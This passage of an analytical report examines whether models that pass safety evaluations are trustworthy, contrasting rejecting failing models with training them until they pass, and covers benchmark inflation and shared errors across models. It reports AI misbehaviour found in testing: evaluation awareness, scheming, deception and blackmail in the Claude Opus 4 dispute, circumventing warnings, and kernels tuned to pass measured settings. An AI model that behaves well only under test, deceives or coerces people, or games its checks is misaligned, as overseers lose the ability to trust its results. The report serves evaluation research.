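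Another release suggests that OpenAI does not hold every model to the standard of its best one. Soon after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol failed a computer-use safety test 4.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. In a test of whether models try to get around warnings, the rates were 23.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 17.4% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol would therefore pass a rule that compares each model with its direct predecessor, but fail one that requires results as good as GPT-6 Astra's.

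OpenAI has also proposed a threshold for evaluation awareness, in which a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Its September guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines do not cover release. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released it two months later.

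## Rejecting a failing model compared with changing it until it passes

When a model misses a threshold, its developer can discard it and test others until one passes, or train it further until it passes. A pass may mean something different in each case.

### One test used in two ways

An essay published online in March 2025 makes the difference precise with a thought experiment. A developer has many ideas for training an aligned AI, one that really has the goals its developer intended, but only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. For any misaligned model that fails, some small change would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

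Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, throws it away if it fails, and repeats. With the same numbers as the earlier two-type pool, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models would pass out of 1,000. The probability that a passing model is aligned is therefore P(A | T) = 90/180 = 50%, where A means "aligned" and T means "passes the test".

Suppose the developer instead changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. Training moves a model in whatever direction lowers the penalty, and for a misaligned model the nearest such change leaves it misaligned. If this happens to every model that would have failed, all 1,000 pass but only 100 are aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned returns to the base rate of 10%. The essay presents this 10% as likely rather than certain, since nobody can be sure how a penalty will affect training, whereas the 50%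 from rejecting failing models follows from the set-up.

The essay's analogy is a person who wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. The person will probably find a French speaker by stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence. But advertising the prize and the sentence in advance will attract people who have looked up the translation.

Training every model until it passes the test also leaves the mix of untested behaviour unchanged. Rejecting the models that failed would have changed the mix, in this case to half and half.

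Most developers would reject some failing models and change others until they pass. The next table assumes that the developer changes a given share of the failing models just enough to pass, without making any of them aligned, and discards the rest.

| Share of failing models altered | Share of passing models that are aligned |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% |

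The first few repairs cause most of the harm. Only 180 models pass without being changed, while 810 misaligned models fail, so changing a tenth of those failing models until they pass nearly doubles the number of misaligned models that pass.

### Replies to the argument

The 50% figure depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. One reply to the essay was that alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will eventually get a pass either way, so the released model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without filtering.

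The number of failures before a pass is then important evidence. In this extreme case, a model that passes on the first attempt is 50% likely to be aligned, compared with 10% after one failure and about 1% after two. If the ideas were independent, the number of failures wouldn't matter. A single developer's candidates are probably closer to correlated than independent, since the same people design them and often change only a few settings between runs.

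The base rate of aligned models may also be far lower than 10%. If it is 1%, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass a detector as a misaligned one, a pass raises the probability that the model is aligned to just 2%. Passing seven such detectors would raise it to about 56% if they err independently.

A longer reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a test is not always worse than filtering with it. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the base odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, P(T | A) / P(T | not A), and training can change both. It usually makes the test less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. In the example of 1,000 models, training all 810 misaligned failures until they pass would beat filtering if it made slightly more than 400 of them aligned.

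The reply suggests that genuine repairs are more likely early in training, before a model's values have settled and while it is too weak to fake a good answer. It also argues that how close passing and failing models are to each other doesn't determine what training will do. If the rest of the training objective already favours the failing behaviour by ten units, a penalty of one unit may change little.

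Rejecting failing models is also expensive. In the thought experiment, 18% of models pass, so a developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. In the reply's example, each run costs $10 billion. A developer that can afford only one or two runs may have little choice but to repair a failing model.

The essay concedes that ordinary development isn't pure filtering, because engineers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next and usually look for the highest score rather than the first acceptable one. It argues that this process is still closer to filtering than to training on the test, and in practice causes much less overfitting (success on the test that doesn't carry over to new inputs).

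### How a filter becomes a training target

A developer can go from rejecting failing models to changing them until they pass without deciding to. At first, it runs the test suite on finished checkpoints, whose training the results did not influence, and discards the ones that fail. Engineers then use the scores to choose the data and settings for the next run. The new candidates depend on the test questions through those scores, even though the engineers don't train them on the questions.

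Next, someone reads the failed answers and writes training examples to correct them. These examples resemble the test more than they resemble the full range of users' requests, so the correction may work only on the kinds of input the test covers. In the last stage, the developer uses the test score as a reward or puts the test questions into the training data.

Each stage passes more information from the test to the candidates. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a limit on how far this can inflate a score. Suppose a search receives k bits of feedback from a test of N randomly drawn questions, each scored from 0 to 1. With probability 1 − β, the final candidate's average on fresh questions of the same kind is no more than r below its test score, where

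r = √{[(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / 2N}.

For a 500-question test, thirty rounds of development and 95% confidence, the limit depends heavily on what the engineers see after each round.

| Feedback in each round | Total bits | Largest inflation allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the new model beat the best so far | 30 | 16 points |
| The total score | about 270 | 44 points |
| Right or wrong on every question | 15,000 | No useful limit |

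These are worst cases, and the bound holds even for a search designed to inflate the test score. Gallego also shows that inflation of this general size is possible if candidates can distinguish groups of test questions. A search can compare an ordinary candidate with one that does better on group 1 and equally worse on group 2. The difference in their test scores shows which group is more common in the test. After doing this for many pairs of groups, the search can build a candidate that favours the more common group in every pair. Its test score rises, but its average on fresh questions stays the same.

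Models repaired this way will have similar scores because engineers pushed them all towards the same answers. But the repairs may generalise differently. One model may have stopped flattering users altogether, while another has stopped only in conversations that look like the test. Each may also keep any untested habits it had before the repair. As in the earlier fairness experiments, repaired models can disagree more than the originals did.

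*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of building a Tamil language model, describes how a small team ended up mixing the two methods. The team set a selection rule in advance, covering translation, tool use, and safety and identity checks, but no checkpoint met it. Checkpoints from step 700 to step 1,029 failed only one identity item, in which a user falsely claims that the model has already said it is Gemma, a Google model. The team waived that item and chose step 700. It had also trained a revised repair round after a failed test that was meant to end that line of work. The final model made 16 correct tool calls, compared with 14 for an earlier checkpoint, but a manual check found that some faults had gone and new ones had appeared.

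### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

The same question came up in a 2025 public exchange about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which included an assessment of the model's alignment. One critic read the card as describing a loop in which Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model, used the results to guide training, and released a snapshot once it passed enough of them.

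The critic argued that such a loop could release a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them, or one that had learned to behave well only in the specific cases tested. The released snapshot could also have passed by chance, while being as likely as the other snapshots to fail similar tests. If every snapshot has a 10% chance of passing and a company tests twenty independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 88%, but that snapshot would still have a 90% chance of failing a fresh set of similar tests.

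The critic cited Apollo, an outside evaluator that had tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic believed the released version would do better, but Apollo had not tested that version.

Two of the assessment's co-authors replied. The first said that the company had mostly searched for inputs that made the model misbehave, rather than using fixed sets of questions. For some faults, it had documented the behaviour but done little to remove it. When the model resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, the team did not understand why. The only targeted remedy was to train on data just like the test. The team rejected that as too narrow and tried only some general measures to improve the model's behaviour.

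This co-author first said that the company had also left the model's excessive initiative alone, then corrected this to say that it had tried to fix the problem, though probably with little effect. The co-author conceded that the critic's description did fit more routine behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and that searching for bad inputs only postpones the problem, since a developer can keep adjusting a model until its best search finds nothing. The co-author thought that Anthropic had not iterated very hard against the assessment for this release.

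The second co-author said the team's rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team gave less weight to evaluations whose results it had used heavily in training, but it did not deliberately reserve any evaluation for the end. Both co-authors stressed that the assessment was not meant to prove the model safe. The first said the argument for releasing the model rested mainly on its limited ability to cause catastrophic harm.

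The replies weaken the criticism for some behaviours but not for others. The blackmail results were still evidence about the model, because nobody had trained it on similar scenarios. A good refusal score was weaker evidence of how the model would handle requests unlike those used in training. Earlier snapshots offered some protection against a model that hid its faults, since the second co-author expected such a model to have slipped up at some stage, but less against a model that passed by luck.

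The critic wanted the company to reserve some evaluations for the final snapshot, but acknowledged that if the snapshot fails, the company will presumably try to fix it, and the reserved test will then guide development too. Even a test kept out of training can lose value. Experiments published in July 2026 found that training a model against one detector of misbehaviour can make another, held-out detector less accurate.

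### Choosing the best of many versions

Repeated testing can inflate a score even if nobody changes a model in response. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B to Chatbot Arena, both strong candidates for release on internal measures. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine other models between them, although the margins of error overlapped. A developer who published only the better result would gain 38 points, some from a real difference between the versions and some from luck.

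The more models a developer tests, the more chance tends to inflate the best score. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of ten points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. This figure illustrates the size of the effect but does not estimate Meta's gain, because Meta's 27 private variants, and the 16 more that Singh and colleagues found on the vision leaderboard, presumably differed from one another.

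Training on the leaderboard's data had a much larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited.

The cleanest comparison of the two methods is in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026). They trained 36,000 small models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they drew thirty random training configurations, trained a model with each, and picked one winner by its score on a separate validation set and another by its score on the test set. Using the test set this way broke a standard rule of machine learning, but it did little harm. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two methods gave the same test accuracy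 in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same model. On a paraphrase task they gave the same test accuracy in 13% of runs.

In Fregonara and colleagues' main results, the average inflation from choosing among thirty models that had not been trained on the test questions was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of the 24 combinations of model design and task. The ranking of designs barely changed. When they trained models directly on the test questions, every design scored between 98.9% and 100%, so the scores were a much worse guide to the models' real quality.

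That protection disappears if the candidates contain test answers. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) describes a search over prompts for a language model, some of which included two, four or eight of the examples later used to choose among them. The search favoured prompts with more of these examples, whose scores rose on the reused examples and fell on fresh ones. This happened through selection alone, without anyone altering a model to pass.

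Developers can check for inflated scores by splitting a test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) ranks models on a random half of a benchmark's tasks and scores them on the other half, repeating this 200 times. A statistical correction removed most of the inflation in the top-ranked models' scores. Splitting a test cannot show how those models behave on other kinds of input.

### Programs that fit the benchmark

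Gallego tested a search in which each new candidate is a revision of the last winner. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip, for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a new kernel, and the test software checked its answers, measured its speed on a few settings and reported the results. The new kernel replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winner on a setting that the search had never used, such as a different problem size or type of data.

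The searches produced 53 wins, meaning kernels at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings. Sixteen of these (30%) did not keep the gain on the held-out setting. Gallego examined the code of all sixteen. Speeds in the table are multiples of the starting program's speed.

| Cause | Wins | Example: measured speed | Held-out speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning for the measured settings | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
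| Errors in code the test never ran | 2 | 36.5 | Wrong answers |
| A method suited only to the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room to improve on the held-out setting | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

In the first example, a parameter called the degree was 2 in all the measured settings. Opus 4.7's kernel used a fast routine when the degree was 2. The held-out setting had degree 3, so the kernel fell back on a slower routine that the search had never improved. The instructions had forbidden fixing such values in advance, but the kernel didn't break this rule because it read the degree while running and chose a routine then.

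Inspecting the code would have caught that case but not all the others. Another Opus 4.7 kernel contained no special branch and ran 2.1 times as fast as the original on the measured settings. On the held-out setting, it ran at about a third of the original's speed because the same routine appeared fifteen times instead of three and overloaded the chip's fast memory.

Nobody had told the models to exploit the test. With only three measured settings, Gallego's bound gives no guarantee, because after ten rounds of "better or not" feedback it already allows an error larger than the whole scoring range. The kernels that passed the same selection also behaved differently from one another. On one cryptographic task, Gemini's winning kernel gave wrong answers on the held-out setting, while other kernels kept speedups of 4.8 to 27 times.

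The 30% figure is a rough guide to how often this happens. It includes the two harmless cases in the last row, but leaves out four kernels that passed because the task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out setting. When Gallego removed that information and repeated the searches, the special code for the held-out setting disappeared, and one kernel's held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. Gallego also used only one type of chip and ran most searches once. The other 37 wins carried over, so revising against a test produced real improvement in most cases.

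### Image benchmarks after years of reuse

The history of image recognition is more reassuring. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new images collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

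Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that reuse of the old ones was an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy. If reuse had been the cause, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones usually lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a weaker one fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. On average, a model that was one point better on the old test was 1.7 points better on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 points better on the new ImageNet test.

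This is good evidence that a decade of reuse had not ruined the tests for ranking models on similar photographs, but it does not show that the models behaved alike on other kinds of images. The fifty ResNet-50 classifiers described earlier scored nearly the same on ImageNet and still differed widely on pixelated images.

One explanation for the limited harm is that successful methods are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that developed models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. After each search, a fresh agent received only the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and it could largely reproduce the original performance. A description that short can hold little detail about particular test examples.

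Bertran and colleagues also ran searches in which the agent learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. These did at least as well as searches with full numerical scores. A developer may therefore be able to give its engineers much less information from a test without slowing progress.

When the agents could instead access the validation data directly and were told to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce that advantage.

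## Similarity that comes from shared origins

If the thirteen checkpoints that passed all thirty evaluations agree on almost every new request, the evaluations may explain little of that agreement. One developer made all 300 candidates, probably from similar data and with similar methods, and some may be neighbouring checkpoints from a single training run, so the thirteen may have agreed just as closely before anyone tested them.

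### Comparing the survivors with the pool

To tell whether the tests or shared origins made the surviving models alike, a developer can compare how often pairs of survivors disagree on new inputs with how often pairs from the whole pool disagree on the same inputs. The survivors' rate alone is not enough, because a low rate fits either explanation. If survivors disagree on 3% of inputs and pairs from the pool on 3.2%, the tests barely reduced disagreement. If pairs from the pool disagree on 20%, the tests removed most of the variety.

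Any thirteen checkpoints will also be a little more or less alike than the pool by chance, so the developer should compare the survivors with many random sets of thirteen. If a tenth of the random sets agree as closely as the survivors do, the evidence that the tests narrowed the range of behavior is weak.

McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment cannot provide this comparison because none of its models would have failed. Filtering therefore does not explain the models' close agreement on ordinary examples.

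Tests can also narrow a pool by favoring checkpoints from one training run over those from another. Suppose 200 of the checkpoints come from run A and 100 from run B. Two checkpoints from the same run disagree on 4% of new inputs, and two from different runs disagree on 20%. About 45% of random pairs combine the two runs, so average disagreement in the pool is about 11%. If the tests reject everything from run B, the survivors disagree on only 4%. The tests caused that drop, but they wouldn't reduce disagreement for a developer whose candidates all came from run A. Comparing the survivors with rejected checkpoints from their own run would show whether the drop came only from selecting between runs.

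### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority output. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes. Engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.

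Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It based this decision on fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of radar echoes fits inside a circle of a given size.

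The students debugged their programs with fifteen worked examples and any tests they wrote themselves. Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, because a single set might have removed the same faults from every program.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*.

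Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of this task. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, which they had corrected with the help of an earlier experiment.

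Programs can fail together without a common author, because some inputs are hard for almost everyone. Suppose each of the hardest 1% of inputs makes half of all programs fail, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they fail together on 0.25% (1% × ½ × ½), a hundred times as often.

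### Whether testing leaves shared mistakes behind

About half of the faults in the 27 programs involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested several explanations, including that compilers and tests may catch one person's slips more easily than mistakes that many people make. If so, the programs that pass testing would have more similar faults left.

Some of the examples fit this idea. One programmer used a wrong coordinate, which caused 1,297 failures in a million inputs. A program with that failure rate passes 200 tests about 77% of the time. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures, so a program with that mistake has a 96% to 99% chance of passing. However, these are only two of the 45 faults.

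Knight and Leveson's published counts allow a rough comparison between the full pool of programs and those that would have survived a stricter test. The hypothetical test rejects the four programs that failed on more than 0.1% of inputs. The table covers pairs of one Virginia program and one Irvine program, because the published counts list shared failures for those pairs.

| Average over pairs | All 27 programs | The 23 most reliable |
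| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs per million on which one is right and the other wrong | 1,248 | 303 |
| Inputs per million on which both fail | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| Chance that the Irvine program also fails where the Virginia program fails | 2.5% | 11% |

The stricter test would have cut this kind of disagreement by three-quarters, mainly because the remaining programs make fewer errors. But a larger proportion of their failures would be shared. The pattern depends heavily on one Virginia program, which had 323 failures and was involved in nine-tenths of the shared failures in the last column.

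*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* provides a little more evidence. In a later experiment with six programs at the University of California, Los Angeles, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair. Tests after acceptance found five more faults, including another identical pair. The share of identical faults rose sharply, but the comparison rests on two pairs. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures.

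These studies mostly concern programmers who repaired faults, whereas a filter discards the whole program if it fails. The original experiment also can't show how its 200 acceptance tests affected similarity, because very few programs failed them and the surviving set was nearly the same as the initial pool.

### The same task for coding agents

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 AI models in five coding tools. They asked each model for three programs, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

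Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. On those million inputs, each matched the reference program on all 241 results, so they were indistinguishable. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

One mistake accounts for nearly all of this. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program using the wrong circle would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

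Ron and colleagues' counts of matching pairs and failing groups of three imply that eighteen programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that sixteen of them failed on no others. These programs came from different tools and between them covered all three languages. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and nearly all the remaining failures came from those 419 inputs.

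Who made the models and tools still seemed to matter. None of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, while each of the other four tools produced at least one program that did. This difference is unlikely to be luck, although some of the eleven came from the same model working in different languages.

The acceptance tests had little chance of catching the circle mistake. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests with probability

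(1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Catching it with 95% probability would take about 7,150 tests. The least reliable program failed on 10,469 inputs in a million and had a 12% chance of passing 200 tests. Still, all 75 programs in the two experiments had failure rates below 1.5%, the limit that passing 200 tests would suggest for a model chosen in advance.

Programs with the same single mistake pass or fail together if they take the same tests. If each of the sixteen programs with only the circle mistake takes its own 200 tests, one or two of them will typically fail. If all sixteen take the same 200 tests, there is a 92% chance that they all pass and an 8% chance that they all fail. AI developers usually give every candidate the same evaluations, so an evaluation that exposes a shared fault can eliminate every candidate that has it, but one that misses the fault may leave it in most of the candidates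 that pass.

The repeat experiment cannot show whether the tests made the 48 programs more alike, because Ron and colleagues excluded all 21 rejected attempts from the million-input run. The disagreement rate in the original pool is therefore unknown. The tests mostly screened out broken software. Of the rejected attempts, twelve had failed to produce the required program, five crashed immediately and only four gave wrong results.

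Both experiments used random generation for the million inputs, much as they had for the acceptance tests, so the inputs were untested but not off-distribution. The results show that programs that pass the same kind of test can share rare failures on new inputs of that kind. How similarly the programs would behave on kinds of radar data that the random generator never produced remains untested.

### When accurate language models make the same mistakes

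Kim and colleagues' study of language models comes closer to comparing strong candidates with a pool. When two models missed the same question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and 60% of the time on HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard. Both rates are well above chance.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. Their coefficients give the following estimates for two models from different companies, with their other recorded characteristics held fixed. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above or below average accuracy.

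| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both high | 45% | 74% |
| Both average | 40% | 60% |
| One high, one low | 38% | 58% |
| Both low | 39% | 52% |

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially on HELM. Coming from the same company raised this similarity by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on HELM. Sharing a basic architecture raised it by about eight points on Hugging Face, but HELM lacked consistent information about architecture.

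If a developer kept only the accurate models from either leaderboard, those models would therefore agree more often when wrong than the whole pool did. This doesn't necessarily mean that they process questions more similarly. Accurate models miss fewer easy questions, so more of their errors come from trick questions, which can lead different models to the same wrong answer.

Suppose a test has 20 trick questions and 80 ordinary ones. Models that miss a trick question all pick the same wrong option, while models that miss an ordinary question pick one of three wrong options at random. Weak models miss half of each kind, and strong models miss half of the trick questions and 5% of the ordinary ones. Assume the models err independently within each kind. Two weak models miss about 25 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer to 47% of them. Two strong models miss about five of the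 same questions, nearly all of them trick questions, and give the same wrong answer to 97%. Agreement on shared errors roughly doubles, even though on either kind of question, two strong models that both err are no more likely than two weak ones to give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being nearly right. Real tests contain both. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, several of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Models also tended to reject options such as "none of the above" even when those options were correct. Models with no shared origin could easily all get such questions wrong.

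Accurate models may also share more of their training. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. If both models passed a high threshold, the group of passing models would gain a pair of near-copies, even though the threshold had changed neither model. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the trend.

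The Colombian study illustrates how easily two models can look related just because both are accurate. When it grouped fifteen models by how often they chose the same option, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study takes this as a sign that competence matters more than shared origins. But its measure counts correct answers as agreement, and Opus and Gemini were right so often that they had to agree on at least 77% of questions, compared with a minimum of 67% for Opus and Sonnet.

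Answer format can create another misleading pattern. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest pattern across 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference followed the letter instead of the content. This pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After a correction for guessing, the remaining marginal pattern came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

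Kim and colleagues' regression is good evidence that more accurate models on public leaderboards share more of their mistakes, but weak evidence that raising a threshold would make one developer's candidate models more alike. The leaderboards mix models from many companies, sizes and generations, while a developer's candidates may differ only slightly in accuracy. The study also measured accuracy and agreement on the same questions, so it did not test whether models agree on new kinds of input.

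### Similar errors without a high threshold

If demanding tests were the main cause of similarity, models that perform badly should make more varied mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked fifteen openly available models to estimate 529 quantities that people can normally only guess at. On any one attempt, the models came within a factor of about three of the right answer on only 12% to 34% of questions, so they would have failed any demanding test of estimation.

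The fifteen models still made similar errors. All of them tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that general tendency, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. When one model guessed far too high on a question, others usually did too.

Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, so family membership did not explain the similarity. Errors in the answer key explained little of it either. An audit flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly having wrong answers, and removing them changed the models' average error on a question by only about 5%. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not determine whether the remaining similarity comes from training on similar text or from the questions themselves. The models were not good at estimation, though they had presumably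 met their makers' standards for release.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation in forecasting, though the figure is harder to interpret. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster.

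Part of that correlation comes from the way Spiro calculates errors. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they tend to move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of

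0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

Two random forecasters would therefore look more alike than the real models did. The 0.77 correlation cannot show how much the models have in common, although it does not prove that they are unrelated, since real forecasts partly follow the outcomes. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. A fair comparison would need people's individual forecasts on the same questions, with errors calculated the same way.

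Spiro suggests that shared training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could all make models' errors alike, but the study did not separate these causes. All three would take effect before a developer applied any threshold to finished models.

### Similar answers where nothing is right or wrong

Accuracy thresholds cannot directly explain similar answers to questions with no correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

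Some answers matched almost word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but say the causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details private.

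Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they will score well above random pairs even if their ideas differ. This explains some of the gap between the similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 and the 0.1 to 0.2 found for random pairs of answers to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that among pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% had similarities above 0.8, the level they treated as the original study's main sign of convergence.

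A real effect remained, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed that the river metaphor is popular, finding it in 80% of 750 answers from fifteen newer models. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so models that give similar answers by default can still give different ones.

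Comparing time to a river doesn't raise a model's score on any mathematics or coding test, so the preference probably comes from training. Human writers also use the metaphor often, and neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so the models may have learned a common human habit without becoming more alike than people are.

Similar meanings in two models' open-ended answers also poorly predict whether the models make the same mistakes elsewhere. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* collected answers from 38 models to the same 100 requests, then tested the models on ten benchmarks. After adjustment for capability, the difference in meaning between two models' answers had almost no correlation (−0.019) with how often they gave the same wrong answers on the benchmarks.

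Differences in how the models constructed their text predicted shared mistakes slightly better. The study measured these differences by compressing pairs of answers together, because a compression program can store two texts in less space if they share sequences. It compared the results with those for scrambled versions of the same texts to remove the effect of similar character frequencies.

Models whose text had less in common by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers. After adjustment for capability and meaning, the correlation between difference in text and shared wrong answers was −0.216, with an interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The chance level accounted for wrong options that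 many models choose, but not for some questions being harder than others, which may be why even the least similar pairs scored above zero.

The requests and the benchmarks shared no questions, so this link probably reflects something about the models that holds across different kinds of task. However, the link is weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs. The study compared released models without applying a threshold, so it offers evidence about how alike a pool of models can be before filtering, but not about the effect of filtering on that similarity.

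## Models that pass the same tests for different reasons

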